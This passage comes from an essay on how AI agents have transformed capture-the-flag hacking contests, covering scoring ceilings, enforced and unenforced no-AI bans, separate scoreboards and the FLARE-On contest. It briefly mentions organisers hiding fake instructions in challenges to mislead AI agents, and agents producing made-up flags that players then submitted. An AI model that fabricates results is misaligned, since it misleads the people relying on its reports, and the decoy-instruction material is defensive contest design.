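The gap barely changed between 2023 and 2025, then disappeared in 2026, when all of the top 50 teams solved every challenge and only speed separated them. The median time to the first solve of a hard challenge fell from about 40 minutes to five.

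CyLab's researchers considered whether easier puzzles, leaked answers or stronger entrants could explain the fast solves of 2026. They say the difficulty hadn't changed, but that is the organisers' opinion of their own puzzles. Their argument against leaks is better, because leaked answers usually produce a late burst of solves among lower-ranked teams. The fast solves began as soon as the contest opened, among the top-ranked teams and on new puzzles.

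Other contests changed at about the same time. At BSidesSF, a Jeopardy contest in San Francisco, only the winning team came close to solving everything in 2025, but 16 teams solved everything in 2026. Include Security's player, who came fifth there playing alone in 2025, estimated that the same performance without AI would have placed about 75th a year later. In Hack The Box's contest for company teams, the number of teams that completed every challenge rose from two in 2024 to three in 2025 and 15 in 2026, although Pogorelec notes that the contest's design also changed.

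AI may not explain all of the increase in speed. Security Boulevard's *The Death of the CTF* (2026) covers 423 practice machines that Hack The Box released between 2017 and 2025. The time before somebody took full control of a new machine fell by about 16 per cent a year over that period. The period began well before language models were useful for hacking, but the sharpest falls came after they arrived.

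### Is the Jeopardy format to blame?

Debono thinks the problem is the Jeopardy format, in which a team either solves a challenge or doesn't, so every team can reach the same maximum score. Once AI brings many teams close to that maximum, the remaining differences depend on luck or on who paid for more computing. He argues that writing harder puzzles won't help for long, because a new model that can solve them may be released the day before the contest.

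Debono prefers challenges that measure how well each team's solution does against the others. In June 2026 he ran one, minions-in-16k, a shooting game in which teams had to reverse-engineer the game program and its network messages, then build cheats and bots to beat one another. One player noticed a weakness in a rival's bot and exploited it from above. Debono was pleased with how well the ranking reflected each team's effort, but he wrote the challenge himself and this was a single trial. He also admits he doesn't know how to extend the idea to cryptography or websites.

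Debono dismisses contests to write the shortest possible program because language models are very good at improving a score step by step. The same objection weakens his case for contests between bots, as he partly concedes, because a bot that wins or loses matches also has a score to improve. He hopes that a complicated enough game will always contain some advantage that a person notices and the other teams' models miss. People who write hard Jeopardy puzzles have much the same hope.

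Jeopardy contests can still separate teams when AI is absent. The 2026 final of LakeCTF, a Swiss contest, used the format and banned AI. The winners scored 1,843 points, the runners-up 1,829 and the last of the ten teams 657. Debono mentions that LakeCTF gives unusually large rewards for hard challenges, which would have widened the gaps, but the teams plainly weren't all near the maximum score. Jeopardy scoring therefore fails when the puzzles are too easy for the entrants, and AI has made them too easy in far more contests. This is nearly the same as Debono's conclusion for organisers who must allow AI, but not for those who can keep it out.

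Players may not want the alternatives either. In 2026, HFCTF, part of the Canadian security event Hackfest, tried a King of the Hill challenge, in which teams compete for the same position throughout the event. According to *A Look Back on HFCTF 2026 and Where Are We Headed* (dax, 2026), most players preferred the usual format, partly because each team had to keep someone on that challenge the whole time. First-solve bonuses also annoyed people because, with so many challenges, the bonus often went to whoever happened to open the right one first.

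### Banning AI

LakeCTF's *The no-LLM policy* forbids everything from agents to autocomplete in a code editor, except machine translation. The organisers considered allowing free models, or chatbots without agents, but decided that a total ban was easier to understand and that free models might soon be able to solve the puzzles anyway. To the question of how they would enforce the ban, they answered "We won't." They argue that players have always been able to share flags or get outside help, and that contests have always depended on trust.

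The final brought 80 players to the university EPFL for eight hours and about 20 challenges. Luca Di Bartolomeo, a founder of the contest, told EPFL (2026) that the organisers were "very surprised" by how much players liked the ban on AI. A member of the winning team said it was fun to play as they had in the old days. These players had accepted the rule, travelled to the final and enjoyed it, and they were talking to the host university. Their comments show that some very good players want contests without AI, but not how many. They are also weak evidence of whether an unenforced ban would work online, where no rival or organiser is in the room.

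RITSEC, the student security club at the Rochester Institute of Technology, tried to enforce its AI ban at its spring 2026 contest, which had 36 challenges and about 800 teams. Players could ask a chatbot to explain a general idea but couldn't give it the challenge files. The organisers wrote several puzzles that would take a good player 20 or 30 minutes to understand but that an AI could solve almost at once, then asked teams with suspiciously fast solves to explain their methods. Players who had done the work usually explained it enthusiastically, while many of the others sent neatly formatted text that a model had obviously written.

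The clearest evidence was flags that agents had made up and players had submitted without looking at them. RITSEC disqualified more than 100 teams, including 28 of the 36 that took part from CTFtime's top 50.

That rate can't be applied to the whole field, because the organisers mostly checked teams near the top. They were confident they had missed many others. Their methods also worked best against careless players. Somebody who waited half an hour, read the model's reasoning and explained it in their own words would probably have passed. About 20 teams appealed and one succeeded, so at least one disqualification was a mistake. The organisers also banned two teams they believed were run by staff of the AI companies Anthropic and Z.ai, a Chinese firm.

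BYUCTF, a contest run by students at Brigham Young University, prohibited AI. Its organisers banned 65 teams to get a top ten without rule-breakers, as one of them recounts in *We Had to Ban 65 Teams to Get a Top 10 Leaderboard* (2026). Some of the 65 were banned for sharing flags or using second accounts to get around limits on guessing. AI use was often hard to prove. In most cases, only one member of the team had broken the rules.

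### Separate scoreboards

HFCTF let players choose between an AI and a No-AI contest with the same challenges, and twice as many chose No-AI as chose AI. This is better evidence of what players want than a few enthusiastic quotations, because players had to commit before the contest and accept restrictions. But fewer than 250 people attended, and people willing to spend a weekend at an on-site event may differ from those who play online.

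In the survey afterwards, players were very positive about the split. No-AI players didn't feel they had to use agents to keep up. Their complaints were mostly about the wording and number of rules, especially what counted as giving part of a challenge to an AI tool. The organisers had to act as "AI police", and some puzzle authors were uncomfortable questioning teams. dax plans to keep a similar arrangement next year, but with the same challenges for both groups, because a separate set would need twice as many volunteers or twice as much work from each.

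Other organisers have disagreed about how to allocate prizes. UMassCTF (2026) had an "Old Fashioned" division that allowed chatbots as a learning aid but not agents that solve whole challenges. It gave no prizes in that division, because a prize would reward anyone who used an agent secretly. The security company Fluid Attacks gives most of its prize money to players who don't use AI. Its *Terms of engagement* include an interview in which players reproduce their solutions without AI help. The interviews make cheating harder but take staff time.

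KalmarCTF let teams declare that they had made little use of language models and ranked those teams separately, without prizes. Several players who rated the contest on CTFtime praised the idea. A few favourable comments are weak evidence, because people who leave ratings have usually either enjoyed the event or been badly annoyed by it, but they suggest that some players value a separate ranking even without prizes.

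### Puzzles meant to resist agents

Anti-Slop CTF, a 48-hour online contest in June 2026, took its name from "slop", slang for careless AI output. Its organisers promised puzzles that would reward "creative human intuition" but admitted that some "might still be sloppable", meaning that an AI could solve them with little help. CTFtime (2026) lists 380 teams and a clear winner with 6,258 points.

The spread of scores at Anti-Slop doesn't show that its puzzles resisted agents. The team in 20th place scored 71 per cent as much as the winner, but the gap was similar at BearcatCTF, an ordinary contest, where Orange's AI system came 20th with 70 per cent of the winner's score. To tell whether the puzzles resisted agents, Anti-Slop's organisers would need to know which challenges agents had attempted and failed.

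*CTFs and AI* (Apvrille, 2026) lists more than 30 measures that organisers have tried or considered, nearly all of which have a known workaround. Hiding fake instructions in a challenge can mislead AI agents for a couple of months, until the next models ignore them. Blocking AI websites on the venue's network fails as soon as a player switches to a phone connection. Challenges on offline devices work well but limit what an author can write. Apvrille's own contest, Ph0wn, used some on old Minitel terminals. She also thinks that AI is still fairly poor at optimisation puzzles, the type that Debono considers hopeless.

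Apvrille lists reverse engineering among the subjects most resistant to AI, which is surprising given the results on SRE-Bench. Part of the explanation may be that Ph0wn uses physical devices, while FLARE-On's puzzles are files that an agent can open directly.

HFCTF's players disagreed about such measures. Only two sets of challenges had traps, and these irritated some AI teams, while others wanted more traps to test their systems.

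### A normal tool or the end of the game

People who accept AI in contests often point out that hackers have always used every tool they could get. UC Santa Barbara's long-running contest, iCTF, added challenges about AI agents in March 2026, and the university's *Scoreboard from the iCTF 2026* (2026) presents this as preparation for how security work is changing. *The CTF scene is dead* accepts that players have always used tools, but objects when the model does all the reasoning and the player only copies out the flag.

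Apvrille replies that getting good results from AI takes skill. On one pair of Ph0wn challenges, one team said AI had solved everything automatically, while three said it hadn't helped at all. The essay argues that this skill is shallow, because most of the necessary software is free or easy to generate. The results from BSidesSF partly support both views. Include Security's player solved almost every challenge with Claude Code and a one-line prompt, but needed a faster system to get anywhere near the top ten. The winners had one, which ran several models at once and passed useful discoveries between them. They then published it, so next year's entrants can start with the same advantage.

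Another common comparison is with chess, which survived the arrival of computers that play better than any person. The essay answers that chess players use engines to train and analyse but can't use them during serious games. That is true of games played at a board, but international correspondence chess, which people play from home over many months, allows engines, and most games at its highest level now end in draws. An online hacking contest is more like correspondence chess, including in its large number of ties.

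Programming contests have also started banning language models, and someone in an online discussion asked why hacking contests couldn't do the same. lina replied that programming contestants submit a program, which may contain signs of AI use, while hacking contestants submit only a flag. A player who has seen the answer can easily invent a believable story about finding it. RITSEC's experience suggests that many cheaters don't bother to do this, but they could learn to.

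The argument about learning is harder to settle. People who defend contests point out that beginners can still work through puzzles by hand. The essay argues that contests motivated beginners by letting them watch themselves climb the rankings, and that this stops working when agents hold the places above them. It recommends practice sites instead. LakeCTF's organisers have also found that beginners lose interest when their friends get the answer from ChatGPT.

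CyLab's figures are consistent with this complaint but do not prove that people learn less. Before AI tools were widely available, 84 per cent of returning picoCTF players improved their percentile rank, compared with 41 per cent afterwards. The researchers suggest that some players may have let AI do work that would have taught them something. But percentile rank also depends on how other players perform, and nearly half of active newcomers in 2026 solved at least one hard challenge, roughly double the usual share. A returning player could therefore have learned a great deal and still fallen in rank.

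Defenders of the current format also point to the hardest contests. In April 2026 Include Security reported that agents still couldn't solve most challenges at DEF CON and hxp without help. The essay counters that players reach such finals through easier qualifying rounds, which agents can win. The report and the essay both predate GPT-6 Astra's appearance in September, so agents may now be able to solve more of the hardest challenges unaided.

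Apvrille reports that 80 per cent of the players who answered Ph0wn's survey see no issue with AI, but that figure depends on how the answers were worded. It includes 30 per cent who chose "I just want to win, with or without AI" and another 30 per cent who mainly wanted to learn, with or without it. A player could choose either answer and still prefer a contest where nobody used AI. Only 20 per cent chose the answer that welcomed AI as a new way of solving challenges. The survey also can't include anyone who had already stopped playing because of AI.

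Players' own accounts of their AI use are even less reliable. Apvrille has heard players claim in public that they hate AI or use it only for side questions, while organisers see it on nearly every screen. She attributes the discrepancy more to self-deception than to lying, since people like to believe they did the difficult part themselves.

### What would work for FLARE-On

Searches found no public statement by the FLARE team about AI in its contest, and only Merket's account of how a FLARE-On 13 player used it. The debate about AI in other contests is therefore the best available guide, although FLARE-On differs from them in important ways.

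Debono's ceiling has existed since the first edition, which more than 200 people finished long before AI could help. Most of them would have told friends or employers that they had finished, rather than give their rank. AI therefore threatens the meaning of finishing more than that of rank. If an agent can do most of the work, employers can no longer take a name in the hall of fame as evidence that the person can reverse-engineer a program.

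The fixed order also limits how much a player can gain by paying for more agents. At BSidesSF a team could start an agent on every challenge at once, but a FLARE-On player has to solve each puzzle before seeing the next. Running ten agents on the same puzzle may still help, because one may find the answer sooner, but the gain should be smaller than from running them on ten different puzzles.

A ban on AI would be very difficult to enforce. FLARE-On players download files and analyse them at home, so the organisers can't watch their screens or block their connections. Solving speed would be a poor test for AI use over four weeks, since a player who only wants to finish loses nothing by holding a flag for three days. Moving to King of the Hill would suit the contest even less, because the format was a nuisance for HFCTF's teams over one event and a person playing alone can't defend a position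 for a month.

Interviews like Fluid Attacks' would be practical for the first ten finishers but a lot of work for a few hundred. A separate No-AI scoreboard would take much less work. Because FLARE-On's prizes are so small, players who cheated to get onto the scoreboard would gain little except reputation, though that may be enough for somebody looking for a job.

The organisers could also ask players how they found each flag, as the NorthSec contest did in 2026. A yes or no answer would be too crude for somebody like Wu, who used GPT for some steps of the 2025 puzzles and worked out others himself. Xi, Shao and colleagues (2026) defined three levels of AI autonomy in their study of hacking contests, and a similar scale would suit a submission form. Some players would lie, but honest answers from the eight players above Merket would have shown whether any of them beat his agent by hand.
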